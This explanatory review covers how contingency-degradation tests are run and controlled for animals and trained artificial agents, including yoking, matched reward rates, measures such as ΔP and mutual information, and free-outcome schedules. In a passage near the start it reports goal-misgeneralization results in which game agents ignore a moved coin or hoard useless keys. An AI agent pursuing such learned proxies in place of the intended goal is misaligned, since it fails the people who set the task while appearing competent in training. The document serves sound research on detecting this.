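# Yoked controls and matched reward rates in contingency-degradation tests of trained agents

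## What contingency degradation tests, and why reward must be held constant

Contingency degradation tests whether an agent performs an action because of what the action brings about. Psychologists developed it to study learning in animals and have used it with rats, mice, monkeys and people. Researchers can also run it on artificial agents that learned their behaviour from reward. The experimenter first trains the agent to act for a reward, then keeps the reward coming while removing or weakening its dependence on what the agent does. An agent that was acting for the sake of the reward no longer has a reason to act, so the action should die away.

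*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version of the test in which a rat is in a small chamber with a lever and a food tray. The experimenters divided each session into one-second periods, and the first press in any period had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a food pellet. They then began delivering pellets with the same probability in periods without a press, so a rat that didn't press for a second was as likely to get food as one that did. Researchers can run a similar test on a game-playing program that moves about a simulated room. The program first receives a reward of 1 on some of the steps when it presses a virtual lever, and later receives that reward on the same fraction of steps whatever it does.

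The *action* here is the press. The *outcome* is the event that the action was trained to produce, such as a pellet, a coin in a game or a reward of 1. An outcome is *earned* if the action produced it and *free* if it arrives whether or not the agent acts. *Contingency* is the degree to which the outcome depends on the action. Its usual measure is ΔP, the probability of the outcome given the action minus its probability without the action. For the rat above, ΔP is zero. *Contiguity* is closeness in time. A free pellet that happens to drop half a second after a press is contiguous with the press, even though the press didn't cause it. The *context* is everything present throughout a session, such as the chamber, its smell and its lighting, or the fixed scenery of a game. It matters because an agent can learn that the context itself predicts reward.

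### What the test is meant to show

Psychologists divide learned actions into goal-directed and habitual ones. A goal-directed action depends on what the agent has learned about the action's consequences and how much it values them. A habit is triggered by a cue that was present when the action was rewarded in the past. In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, Balleine identifies the training context as the main one of these cues.

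The test uses that difference. As the experimenter raises the probability of the outcome without the action, the action makes less difference to whether the outcome occurs, and eventually makes none. An agent that tracks this should stop. If the experimenter goes further, so that acting prevents the outcome, responding should fall even faster, and Balleine cites experiments in which it did. Weakening the link for one action doesn't affect the performance of other actions. People also revise their stated judgments of how far an action causes its outcome. A habit doesn't depend on a link to the outcome, so a rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing because the chamber looks the same as before.

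Balleine reports that animals respond to a change in contingency early in training but become insensitive to it with continued practice. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) reproduces this pattern in a simulated learner called MDL-C, which has two policies (rules for choosing actions). One adapts quickly to reward. The other is a default that slowly comes to mirror whatever the first does repeatedly, because the learner's objective favours behaviour with a short description. The simulated agent cut its responding quickly when degradation came soon after the start of rewarded training, but took longer to do so after more training. An artificial agent can therefore show the animal result without a separate habit mechanism built in for the purpose.

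Laboratories often read the result as a dichotomy. *Bidirectional coordination of actions and habits by TrkB in mice* states the usual rule that a mouse that responds less in the degraded session counts as goal-directed, while equal responding in the degraded and intact sessions suggests habit. The second inference is less secure. In *Controlling one's world*, a study of marmoset monkeys, Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021) point out that persistence does not necessarily mean habit. An agent might value the action in itself, or it might have failed to notice that anything changed. It might also notice the change and keep responding anyway. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports this kind of gap between knowledge of the contingency and behaviour in people with the disorder.

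*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) argues that a language model agent's behaviour alone does little to narrow down the explanation, because the model could match the human pattern by extrapolating from text it had read. On that view, the strength of the evidence depends on what the experimenter changes and on which explanations predict different effects of that change.

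Such a test is useful for trained agents because reward during training does not show what an agent has learned to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game whose only reward is a coin, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

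Another of their agents earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worth nothing and the detour delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues changed the location or number of objects. Contingency degradation changes what the action does while leaving the scene as it is, so it is well suited to testing whether an agent presses a lever to get the reward or has learned to press it regardless of reward.

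Contingency degradation is easy to confuse with extinction and outcome devaluation. In extinction, the outcome stops altogether, so responding may fall because of frustration at the missing reward as well as learning that the action no longer works. In outcome devaluation, the action still leads to the outcome, but the outcome loses its value, for instance because the animal has just eaten its fill of that food.

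### Why adding free reward is not enough

The obvious way to degrade a contingency is to add free outcomes to the earned ones, but this also increases the total reward. In the rat's schedule, a 20-minute session has 1,200 one-second periods. A rat that presses in half of them earns about 30 pellets while food depends on pressing. If the other 600 periods also deliver a pellet with probability 1 in 20, the same rat gets about 60. If it then presses less, the cause could be either the lost contingency or the doubled food.

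Satiation is the simplest alternative explanation for a drop in responding. An outcome loses value when the agent has had a lot of it, so a full rat works less for food regardless of what it has learned about the lever. The marmoset experiment in *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* shows how large an effect of this sort can be. The monkeys responded for two juices in separate sessions, and the experimenters degraded the link between response and juice for only one of them. Healthy control animals reduced their responding more for the juice with the degraded link. But over ten pairs of sessions they also responded less for the juice whose link was intact, which the experimenters had not expected and attributed to declining motivation as free juice accumulated. If they had run only the degraded sessions, they would have counted the whole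 decline in those sessions as sensitivity to contingency.

Unless its designers build in satiation, an artificial agent gets the same reward for the hundredth coin as for the first. The overall reward rate can still affect learning, because many algorithms compare each reward with a running estimate of expected reward, and free reward shifts that estimate. This can change the size of the updates that follow a press, even if the press produces the same reward as before.

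Collecting free reward also takes time. In the pigeon experiment by B. F. Skinner that Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recount, the birds had five seconds' access to food every 15 seconds, regardless of what they did. A bird that ate throughout each delivery would spend a third of the session at the feeder, unable to peck a key. The competition continues after the food is gone. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, watched pigeons under frequent free food and saw mostly activity directed at the wall that held the feeder, such as approaching it, stepping from side to side, scratching and bumping against it. A rat that stays near the food tray in the same way will press less, even if it has learned nothing about the lever. Critics of the early rat work, including Hammond's 1980 report that rats respond to contingency, objected that free reward might only have strengthened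 approach to the place where reward appeared.

Chance pairings of behaviour and free food complicate the test because they can either weaken or maintain the trained action. Nearly all of Skinner's pigeons developed a stereotyped routine under free food. He thought each bird happened to be doing something when food appeared, did it again, and so was more likely to be doing it at the next delivery. If that is right, free food can strengthen an irrelevant behaviour until it crowds out the trained action, or it can follow the trained action and keep it going. Skinner's account probably does not explain everything pigeons do under free food, since pure accident should produce a different routine in each bird and Timberlake and Lucas saw one predominant pattern. Chance pairings do occur, however. In the mouse procedure of *Social Isolation in Adolescence Disrupts Cortical Development and Goal-Dependent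 Decision-Making in Adulthood*, responses had no programmed effect, yet about 7% of the free pellets arrived within two seconds of a response. A mouse that keeps responding under that procedure may be doing so because of this contiguity, even though no contingency remains.

The context is the hardest of these to deal with. When a pellet arrives, a rat may associate it with the press it just made or with the chamber. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* offers this competition as one possible reason why normal rats learn an action better after spending time in the chamber beforehand: they have already learned that the chamber is a poor predictor of food. Free pellets make the chamber a good predictor, so an animal may expect food simply from being there and wait for it instead of pressing.

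Learning about the context also seems to be at least a large part of learning about contingency. Piquet, Faugère and Parkes (2024), in *A hippocampo-cortical pathway detects changes in the validity of an action*, temporarily suppressed activity in the ventral hippocampus, a brain region that rats need for learning about contexts. The rats became less sensitive to degradation, and further experiments confirmed that the normal effect relies on learning that the context predicts the outcome. A rat apparently learns that its press has become useless partly by learning that the chamber predicts food just as well. But a chamber that delivers twice as much food will also seem like a better predictor, so the comparison needs two chambers that deliver the same amount.

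### Holding reward constant

One remedy is to keep the free outcomes but vary whether they match the earned one. Duan and colleagues trained marmosets to touch one side of a screen for one juice and the other side for another. In a typical test session, a touch had a 0.1 chance per second of earning juice, while free strawberry juice came with a chance of 0.067. When the earned juice was also strawberry, the monkeys touched the screen less. When it was blackcurrant, they touched it about as often as in sessions with no free juice. Free strawberry juice was present in both cases, so general fullness and extra time at the spout cannot account for the difference. The rat experiment described earlier used the same control, with grain and chocolate pellets.

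This design does not rule out satiety, because every drop in the degraded session is strawberry and a monkey might tire of that flavor in particular. Duan and colleagues consider this artifact very unlikely, and their time courses give them some support, since the decline in the degraded condition sped up relatively early in the session, before most of the juice had arrived. The design also requires two outcomes that the agent values separately. A program trained on a single number that sums all rewards has no equivalent of strawberry and blackcurrant unless the experimenter builds one.

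The other remedy is to match the amount of food. In the mouse study of TrkB, the animals first worked for pellets with the link intact. The next day, the experimenters removed the link and delivered free pellets at a rate taken from the earlier session, so the amount of food did not double. Some laboratories add a test without pellets on the following day. This keeps eating time and immediate fullness from affecting the test itself, but it cannot undo whatever the mouse learned about the chamber or the feeder the day before, so the earlier sessions still need matching.

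Matching the schedule is a weaker condition than matching the reward. In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, one group of mice kept pressing for pellets on a schedule that made a pellet available about once a minute, and another group received pellets at random on the same average schedule, regardless of pressing. Mice in the first group got an available pellet only when they next pressed, so a slow mouse would collect fewer than one a minute, while the second group's pellets arrived anyway. Even when the totals are equal, the timing can differ, with pellets bunched together for one animal and evenly spread for the other. Yoking is a stricter control that gives an agent whose actions no longer produce rewards the same outcomes at the same moments as a partner whose actions still do.

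## How contingency is measured

To claim that two agents received the same reward under different contingencies, an experimenter must measure both the reward and the contingency. Psychologists have proposed several measures of contingency, which can give conflicting results for the same session. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps in a simulated room and presses a virtual lever on 400 of them. Forty of those presses produce a reward, and the agent receives no reward on the other 600 steps.

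| | Reward | No reward | Total steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| No press | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| All steps | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

### ΔP, phi and mutual information

The probability of reward given a press is 40/400, or 0.10. Without a press it is 0/600, or 0. ΔP is the difference, 0.10, and the reward rate is 40/1,000, or 0.04 per step.

Now suppose the experimenter delivers the same 40 rewards at random, without regard to the lever. If the agent keeps pressing as often as before, about 16 of them will fall on steps with a press and 24 on steps without one. The probability of reward is then 0.04 with or without a press, so ΔP drops to 0 while the reward rate stays at 0.04.

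In *A Model of Response-Reinforcer Contingency*, Scott (1982) plots each possible schedule as a point in a square. The vertical axis is the probability of reward given a response, and the horizontal axis is the probability of reward given no response. ΔP, the difference between the two, is 0 along the diagonal, which runs from a schedule that never delivers reward to one that delivers it at every opportunity. A schedule with a ΔP of 0 can therefore have any reward rate, so the experimenter has to set the rate separately.

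The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here pressing and reward. Its numerator is the product of the two cells in which press and reward agree (40 × 600) minus the product of the other two (360 × 0). Its denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Phi is therefore 24,000 / √(400 × 600 × 40 × 960) = 24,000 / 96,000 = 0.25.

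Unlike ΔP, phi depends on how often the agent presses. If the agent pressed on 900 steps instead of 400, and a tenth of those presses were still rewarded, ΔP would stay at 0.10 but phi would fall to about 0.10. Most unrewarded steps would also contain a press, so presses would distinguish rewarded steps from unrewarded ones less well.

Scott used phi to predict learning in rats that earned food for pushing a hanging joystick in a target direction. Scott's schedules controlled the proportion of pushes that met the criterion, so the rats did not determine that part of the phi calculation. Across three experiments, shaping towards the target was more effective when phi was higher. This supports phi as a measure of how selectively reward follows one form of a response, although degradation tests usually concern whether the animal responds at all.

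Mutual information measures how much knowing whether the agent pressed reduces uncertainty about the reward. Without that knowledge, the uncertainty on a step is 0.04 × log₂(1/0.04) + 0.96 × log₂(1/0.96), or 0.242 bits. On a step with a press, where the chance of reward is 0.10, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits. On a step without a press it is zero, because reward never comes. The average of these two values, weighted by how often each kind of step occurs, is 0.4 × 0.469 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.188 bits. The mutual information is the initial uncertainty minus this average, about 0.055 bits.

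Mutual information between actions and outcomes can also be calculated for an agent with a dozen actions or several kinds of outcome, for which there is no single ΔP. But it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a press brings reward or prevents it. Estimates from short records also come out above zero even when the press does nothing, because chance imbalances in either direction raise the estimate.

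Dividing mutual information by the total uncertainty about reward gives the share of that uncertainty that the press accounts for. In the example, this is 0.055/0.242, or about 23%. *Information, certainty, and learning* (Harris and Gallistel, 2026) defines contingency as a ratio of this kind, with mutual information divided by the information that would remove all uncertainty. It applies the ratio to the timing of rewards because of a weakness in ΔP.

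### Counting the times nothing happened

Calculating ΔP requires counting the times the agent did not act. Unlike a press, a failure to press has no definite moment, so the count depends on the length of the time bins the experimenter chooses. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* used one-second bins in its human degradation task, as did the rat schedule in the previous section, but half-second or two-second bins would have been just as easy to program.

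The choice of step length affects ΔP even when the events stay the same. Grouping the 1,000-step record into 200 longer steps of five raises ΔP from 0.10 by an amount that depends on how the agent spaced its presses. If it scattered them at random, about 184 of the longer steps contain at least one press and about 37 contain at least one reward, so ΔP is 0.20. If it pressed in long unbroken bouts, only 80 of the longer steps contain presses and about 33 of those contain a reward, so ΔP is 0.41.

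Shorter steps cause a bigger problem for a degradation test because they can hide the effect of free rewards on ΔP. Suppose an agent presses on 400 of 1,000 steps, and 40 of those presses earn a reward. The experimenter then adds free rewards with probability 0.10 on each of the 600 steps without a press. That adds 60 rewards, and ΔP falls from 0.10 to 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. Now divide every step into ten slices, with each press and any reward it earns in the same slice. The probability of reward in a slice with a press is still 40/400, or 0.10. The 60 free rewards are now spread over 9,600 slices without a press, so the probability of reward in those slices is about 0.006. ΔP is therefore about 0.094, close to its value before the free rewards were added.

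*Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (Gallistel, 2025) states the general problem that as the time slices shrink, the number of rewards stays the same, but the number of non-rewards grows without limit and every probability goes to zero. Gallistel mainly criticizes the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of learning in which each reward strengthens an association and each omission weakens it. To simulate an experiment with shocks at random times, Rescorla and Wagner divided the session into imaginary two-minute trials and assumed one shock on 40% of them. The actual rate was 0.26 shocks a minute, and a two-minute stretch could contain zero to three shocks.

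An artificial agent that chooses one action per step avoids the simplest version of this problem because its environment is already divided into steps. The problem returns when a reward can arrive several steps after the action that earned it, since the experimenter must then decide how long to wait before counting an action as unrewarded. For a language model, the unit could be a token, a message or a whole task.

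ΔP also takes no account of whether a cue announces the free outcomes, a difference that affects how mice respond.

### Comparing expected waits

Gallistel's alternative uses waiting times, so it does not require counting non-events. The prospective version divides the average interval between rewards by the average wait from an action to the next reward. A ratio of 1 means that acting gives no information about when reward will come, and the logarithm of the ratio expresses the information in bits.

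In the 1,000-step record, rewards come 25 steps apart on average. If the agent presses at random times, a press has a 0.1 chance of immediate reward and otherwise leaves an average wait of 25 steps, so the expected wait from a press is 22.5 steps. The ratio of the average interval between rewards to this wait is 25/22.5, or 1.11, which is about 0.15 bits. If the same 40 rewards were delivered independently of the lever, the expected wait from a press would be 24 steps, the same as from any other step. Removing the contingency therefore lengthens the expected wait by only 1.5 steps.

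The retrospective version measures the time from each reward back to the most recent action and compares it with the average interval between actions. Here presses come every 2.5 steps on average. With the link between presses and rewards intact, the time back is always zero, because only presses produce rewards. With the link removed, it averages 1.5 steps, a clear difference between two conditions that the forward-looking version barely separates.

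Gallistel recounts an experiment in which pigeons pecked for food on an interval schedule, where food becomes available after an unpredictable time and the next peck collects it. The birds pecked far more often than food became available. Food came within a hundredth of a second of the peck that triggered it, so the retrospective contingency was 1. The prospective contingency was 0, because a peck gave no information about when the next food would come. Anyone who measured only the prospective contingency would have concluded that pecking was irrelevant, although a bird that stopped pecking would have got no food.

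Because these measures are ratios of durations, the units cancel. Gallistel gives the example of an animal that spends six hours in a chamber, hears a noise and gets a shock one second later. The shock rate is one per second during the noise and one per 21,600 seconds in the chamber as a whole. The noise therefore provides log₂(21,600), or 14.4, bits of information. A probability calculated after this first shock would be 1 for both the noise and the chamber, so it would not distinguish between them.

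*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* also calculates its denominator, the contextual reward rate, over the entire session, including the time when the cue is on. ΔP instead compares periods with the action to periods without it. If an agent acts nearly all the time, there are few periods without the action, but the overall reward rate can always be calculated.

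Lever experiments by Gallistel and Shahan are the most relevant evidence for actions. Rats first spent a long time in a chamber with neither food nor a lever. A lever was then introduced that produced food after a delay of two minutes in one experiment and 16 minutes in the other. In most pairs, the rat whose presses produced food pressed more than its yoked partner after the first rewarded press. Contiguity was poor because the food came minutes after the press, but presses and food had both been so rare beforehand that the delay was short by comparison.

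Most of the quantitative support comes from experiments on cues, not actions. Harris and Gallistel trained 14 groups of rats with a light that preceded food. They varied the ratio of the average interval between feedings to the average wait from light to food, from 1.5 to 300. The higher the ratio, the fewer trials the rats needed before they responded to the light. The effect was weaker than in earlier work with pigeons, where doubling the ratio halved the number of trials needed over most of the range. The slopes fitted to the rat data imply a cut of a little over a third. The ratio clearly affects how fast an animal learns about a cue, but the exact relationship may vary with species or procedure. Harris and Gallistel did not test whether the ratio also predicts how fast responding falls after degradation.

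### Correlating response rate with reward rate

An agent could also detect a contingency by noticing that it gets more reward in periods when it acts more. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, build a theory of goal-directed action on this idea, which goes back to Baum's work in the 1970s. Their simulated agent divides time into samples and, in most simulations, remembers the last 20, each 20 seconds long. It counts the responses and outcomes in each sample and computes the correlation between the two counts (their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations). The higher the correlation, the more the agent responds.

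The measure distinguishes two common schedules. On a *ratio* schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing a reward, so reward rate is proportional to press rate. If one press in 20 is rewarded, 20 presses a minute produce one reward a minute on average, and 40 produce two. On an *interval* schedule like the pigeons', a reward becomes available only after some time has passed. If that takes 30 seconds on average and presses come at random, 20 presses a minute produce about 1.8 rewards a minute, and 40 produce about 1.9. Pressing faster adds almost nothing because it doesn't make rewards available sooner.

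*Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* compared press rates with reward rates before and during sessions in which punishment suppressed pressing. On the ratio schedule, the relationship was a straight line, with a correlation of 0.89. On the interval schedule, it was a curve that flattened out, so a rat could press much less and lose relatively little reward.

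The difference between ratio and interval schedules appears to affect what the animal learns. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1983 experiment in which Dickinson and colleagues trained rats on the two schedules and matched either the probability that a press produced food or the overall reward rate. Making the food unattractive afterwards reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule, so their behaviour was more goal-directed even though reward was matched.

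Interval schedules also differ from ratio schedules in that they reward slow pressing, because the longer an animal pauses, the more likely it is that a reward will be waiting. To remove this effect, Kuch and Platt designed the *regulated-probability interval* schedule. It sets the chance that the next press will be rewarded at t/(Tm), where t is the time the agent took over its last m presses and T is the intended interval between rewards. Perez, Zhukovsky and colleagues (2016) give an example with m = 10 and T = 10 seconds in *Human instrumental performance in ratio and interval contingencies*. The next press has a 0.05 chance of reward if the last ten presses took five seconds, and a 0.1 chance if they took ten. Rewards come about ten seconds apart at either speed, and pausing just before a press doesn't raise its chance of reward.

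This schedule should separate the two explanations. If animals press slowly on interval schedules because a press is more likely to be rewarded after a pause, they should press as fast on the regulated schedule as on a matched ratio schedule. If they are responding to the correlation between press rate and reward rate, they should press slowly on the regulated schedule too, since pressing faster brings no more rewards on either interval schedule.

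In the rat version (Perez et al., 2018), hungry rats pressed a lever for food on matched ratio, interval and regulated-probability schedules. Perez and Dickinson report that the rats pressed less on the standard interval schedule, but showed no lasting difference between the ratio and regulated schedules. Tanno and Sakagami had earlier found the same in rats. At first sight, this result counts against the correlation theory and supports the explanation based on the payoff for pausing.

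The theory can accommodate the result because it depends on the correlation the animal experiences, which varies with how much its pressing varies. For example, the 1,000-step record can be divided into 50 samples of 20 steps, with an average of eight presses each. If the agent scatters its presses at random, the expected correlation between presses and rewards across samples is about 0.25, the same as phi. If it alternates between samples full of presses and samples with none, the correlation is about 0.76. If it presses exactly eight times in every sample, the correlation is undefined because the number of presses doesn't vary. ΔP, calculated on single steps, is 0.10 in all three cases.

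Perez and Dickinson expect pressing to become more uniform with practice, which lowers the experienced correlation even on a ratio schedule. Pressing is then controlled mostly by a habit process driven by the probability that a press is rewarded, and their model predicts equal pressing on matched ratio and regulated schedules after long training. The rat result is therefore compatible with an effect of rate correlation earlier in training, but isn't direct evidence for one.

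Other experiments have found differences between schedules even when rewards were matched. Dawson and Dickinson found that rats pulled a chain faster on a ratio schedule than on a matched regulated one. Perez and colleagues had 45 students insert virtual coins into dispensers to win sweets, with the chance of winning matched between the two schedules. Response rates did not differ during training, but when the students could choose between dispensers, they put fewer coins into the one on the regulated schedule. Pérez's *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* later reported that people responded more on ratio than on interval schedules, whether the chance of reward or the reward rate was matched. Perez and Dickinson treat the cases where a difference between ratio and regulated schedules remains as an anomaly for their model.

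The pattern of an animal's pauses can also preserve the correlation. On schedules with a fixed interval between opportunities for food, animals pause after each delivery. *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View* notes that the pause grows with the interval. Perez and Dickinson argue that this alternation between slow and fast responding sustains the experienced correlation however long training lasts. They cite a study in which responding on a fixed-interval schedule stayed sensitive to the value of the outcome after extended training, while responding on a random-interval schedule did not.

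The theory also distinguishes degradation from extinction. When reward stops completely, the agent has no outcomes to correlate with its responses, so in the model its goal-directed tendency does not change. Responding stops because a separate habit process becomes inhibitory. During degradation, free outcomes allow the agent to keep calculating the correlation, which can fall to zero. The model therefore predicts that degradation, unlike extinction, should make responding insensitive to later changes in the outcome's value. Perez and Dickinson knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

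### Contingency when actions depend on the situation

The measures described so far don't account for relationships between presses and the rest of the environment. A trained agent's policy chooses actions based on the state, meaning what the agent can observe or remember about its situation. If reward also depends on the state, actions and rewards can be correlated even though neither affects the other.

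Suppose a lamp is lit on 400 of the 1,000 steps. Reward arrives on a tenth of the lit steps whatever the agent does, and never on unlit steps. The presses of an agent that presses on every lit step and no others have no effect on reward, but they produce exactly the table at the start of this section, with a ΔP of 0.10, a phi of 0.25 and 0.055 bits of mutual information.

One remedy is to calculate ΔP separately within each state. This requires an agent that sometimes presses and sometimes doesn't in each state. If a tenth of lit steps and no dark steps are rewarded, regardless of pressing, an agent that presses on 360 of the 400 lit steps and 60 of the 600 dark steps will get about 36 rewards on lit steps with a press and four on lit steps without one. ΔP is 0 in each state, but the raw ΔP over the whole session is still about 0.08. To combine the states into one figure, the experimenter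 weights each state's ΔP by how often that state occurs.

This method works only if the list of states includes everything that influences both the action and the reward. For instance, an agent with memory might press more after a long time without reward, and the schedule might also depend on that time. The method fails for the agent that always presses when the lamp is lit, because there are no lit steps without a press to compare.

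The more secure remedy is to have the experimenter choose the actions at random. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general logic. It distinguishes the probability of an event given that another was observed from its probability given that the experimenter made the other happen, which is written with the operator "do". The interventional version of ΔP is P(outcome | do(action)) − P(outcome | do(no action)). If a coin toss decides whether to press on each step of the lamp example, about 500 steps have a press and 500 do not, with about 20 rewards in each group, so the difference is 0. If presses instead produce a reward a tenth of the time, there are about 50 rewards in the first group and none in the second, so the difference is 0.10.

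Déletang and colleagues used interventions to find out what guided an agent's choices, which is the other half of a degradation test. They trained agents to collect a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. For one agent, the floor was always sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. A second agent trained with every combination of floor and pill location. Without intervention, in mazes with the usual pairing, both agents went left 99.6% of the time when the pill was on the left.

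The researchers then moved the pill independently of the floor. With the pill on the left, the second agent still went left 99.6% of the time, but the first agent, whose choices followed the floor, did so only 53.6% of the time. Observation could not have revealed this, because the floor and the pill had always indicated the same direction during observation. A raw ΔP calculated from a policy's own behaviour has the same limitation.

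Such interventions are much easier in software than with rats. Déletang and colleagues describe a simulator that can rewind an episode, change what happens at a chosen moment and run a new branch from there. An experimenter could start two copies of an episode from the same point with the same random seed, force a press in one and prevent it in the other, and compare the rewards that follow.

ΔP can depend on how long rewards are counted after each forced action. The key-collecting agent from the previous section earned nothing at the moment it picked up a key, so a one-step ΔP for that action would be 0 even when the key later opened a chest. Counting rewards over a longer window, with the policy choosing its own actions after the forced one, would include the delayed effect.

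Random actions also change the reward rate. In the case where presses are rewarded a tenth of the time, pressing on half the steps raises the rate from 0.04 to 0.05. If the agent is still learning, it may also learn from the forced presses. Measuring the contingency on separate copies with fixed weights is cleaner and lets the agent under test choose its own actions.

### Programmed and obtained contingency

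The *programmed* contingency, which follows from the probabilities in the schedule, may differ from the *obtained* contingency, which is what one agent actually experienced. Scott points out that the programmed probability of reward without a response is irrelevant to a subject that responds on every trial, because it never experiences that part of the schedule.

Heavily trained agents are likely to respond so often that they get little evidence of a degraded contingency. Suppose an agent presses on 990 of 1,000 steps, and the experimenter degrades the contingency by giving free rewards with probability 0.10 on the ten steps without a press. The programmed ΔP is 0, but there is about a 35% chance that none of those ten steps contains a reward. The agent would then have experienced the same relation as before degradation, and continued pressing may only mean that it had no evidence of a change.

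Chance also matters when the agent samples both options well. Suppose the agent presses on 400 steps and doesn't press on 600, and every step has a 4% probability of reward. The programmed ΔP is again 0, but the obtained value has a standard error of about 0.013, so many runs will differ from zero by 0.01 or more. A difference of 0.01 is a tenth of the original contingency, and it could encourage pressing in one run and discourage it in another.

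In experiments with cues, the experimenter decides how often the cue appears and can make sure that the subject experiences reward both with and without it. In experiments with actions, the subject decides how often to act. An experimenter who works with artificial agents can regain some of that control by forcing a share of the actions or running longer sessions, but still needs the agent's own record to show which contingency it experienced. For a learning agent, that record should cover the period before any change in responding, because once the agent starts to press less, it samples more steps without a press, which alters the contingency it goes on to experience.

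## Free-outcome schedules and what each one holds constant

A free-outcome schedule sets when free outcomes arrive. Laboratories have used several schedules, and each holds some features of training constant while others change. The two most important features are the probability that a press produces the outcome and the total reward, earned and free combined.

### A separate probability for each second

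Early experimenters had trouble setting a contingency that stayed constant when the animal changed its behaviour. On an interval schedule, faster pressing brings hardly any more reward, so any change in the rate of pressing changes the reward per press.

Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency Upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, held ΔP constant by setting the probability of an outcome separately for each second of the session. As Perez and Dickinson describe it, the first press in a second produced the outcome with one fixed probability, and a second without a press could end in a free outcome with another. ΔP is the difference between these two probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how many seconds contain a press. Only the first press in a second counts, so a rat that presses in rapid bursts still gets fewer outcomes per press. An artificial agent that takes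 one action per step can't press in bursts within a step.

Hammond trained 57 rats to press for water under a high positive contingency, then moved them to a lower positive, zero or negative contingency. Under the negative contingency, water was less likely in a second with a press than in a second without one. Pressing declined when the contingency weakened or turned negative.

The rats that moved to a zero contingency are the most informative, because Hammond kept water following their presses as often and as promptly as before. Extinction therefore can't explain the decline in pressing. A simple account in which rats press because water has closely followed pressing can't explain it either, since these rats should then have kept pressing.

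The amount of water did change, and Perez and Dickinson note that handling and consuming the extra outcomes might have interfered with pressing. In the 1,000-step example, 400 presses earn 40 rewards, and adding free rewards with probability 0.10 on each of the other 600 steps raises the total to 100.

Hammond's zero contingency became a common design. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* and *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior in a Rat Model* used it with a probability of 0.05 for both earned and free pellets. In the cocaine study, training sessions ended after at most 20 pellets. Degradation sessions had no such limit, and a rat could expect about 60 pellets in each.

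### Why payoff and total reward can't both stay the same

An experimenter who wants to keep the total at 40 can set both probabilities to 0.04 instead. ΔP is still zero, but the probability that a press is rewarded falls from 0.10 to 0.04.

| Schedule | Reward probability with a press | Reward probability without a press | ΔP | Total rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 40 |
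| Partial degradation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 70 |
| Zero contingency, original payoff | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 100 |
| Zero contingency, original total | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 40 |

Reducing the number of rewards per press can reduce pressing even when the contingency is intact. Perez and Dickinson cite a 1983 experiment in which Mazur varied how many times hungry rats had to press for food. The rats pressed more slowly when each press was less likely to earn food. Mazur limited the number of food deliveries per session to keep hunger roughly constant, and timed pressing only from the first press after each delivery to exclude eating time. A 60% drop in rewards per press could therefore slow a rat's pressing even without free outcomes.

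Under a zero contingency, no choice of probabilities preserves both the probability that a press is rewarded and the total reward per step, unless the agent presses on every step. Let *f* be the fraction of steps with a press and *p* the probability that a press is rewarded in training, when there are no free rewards. Total reward per step in training is then *fp*. Under a zero contingency, reward has the same probability *r* on every step, whether or not the agent presses, so *r* is also the total reward per step. Preserving the reward probability of a press requires *r* = *p*, and preserving the total requires *r* = *fp*. If *p* > 0, both can hold only if *f* = 1. An agent that always presses would get the same reward before and after degradation, so it would have no evidence of the change.

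Intermediate values of *r* change both the average reward per press and the total number of rewards. Setting *r* to 0.07 lowers the first by 30% and raises the second by 75%. Changing the comparison agent doesn't help either. An agent with an intact contingency could match the total of 100 rewards under Hammond's method by making 400 presses, each rewarded with probability 0.25. But its presses would then produce two and a half times as much reward on average as those of the agent with the degraded contingency.

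Total reward is easiest to match between the original and degraded schedules when the agent acts on almost every step. Suppose a press is rewarded with probability 0.10, and the degraded schedule adds free rewards with the same probability on steps without a press. Over 1,000 steps, the expected total rises only from 90 to 100 for an agent that presses on 900 of them, but from 5 to 100 for one that presses on 50.

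Both zero-contingency schedules are worth running because they have opposite weaknesses. One keeps the payoff for pressing unchanged but adds free reward, so a fall in pressing might be due to the extra reward. The other keeps total reward unchanged but lowers the payoff for pressing, which might itself cause the fall. A fall under both schedules is harder to dismiss, since a critic would need a different explanation for each.

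### Free delivery at the agent's previous reward rate

Rate-matched delivery, used in the mouse study of TrkB, also keeps the total constant. Responses do nothing, and outcomes keep arriving at the earlier rate. *Social Isolation in Adolescence Disrupts Cortical Development and Goal-Dependent Decision-Making in Adulthood* matched the rate to each mouse. The mice had learned to poke their noses into two openings for food. In the degraded session, only one opening was available, and poking it did nothing. In the non-degraded session, the other opening was available, and about half of the responses produced a pellet.

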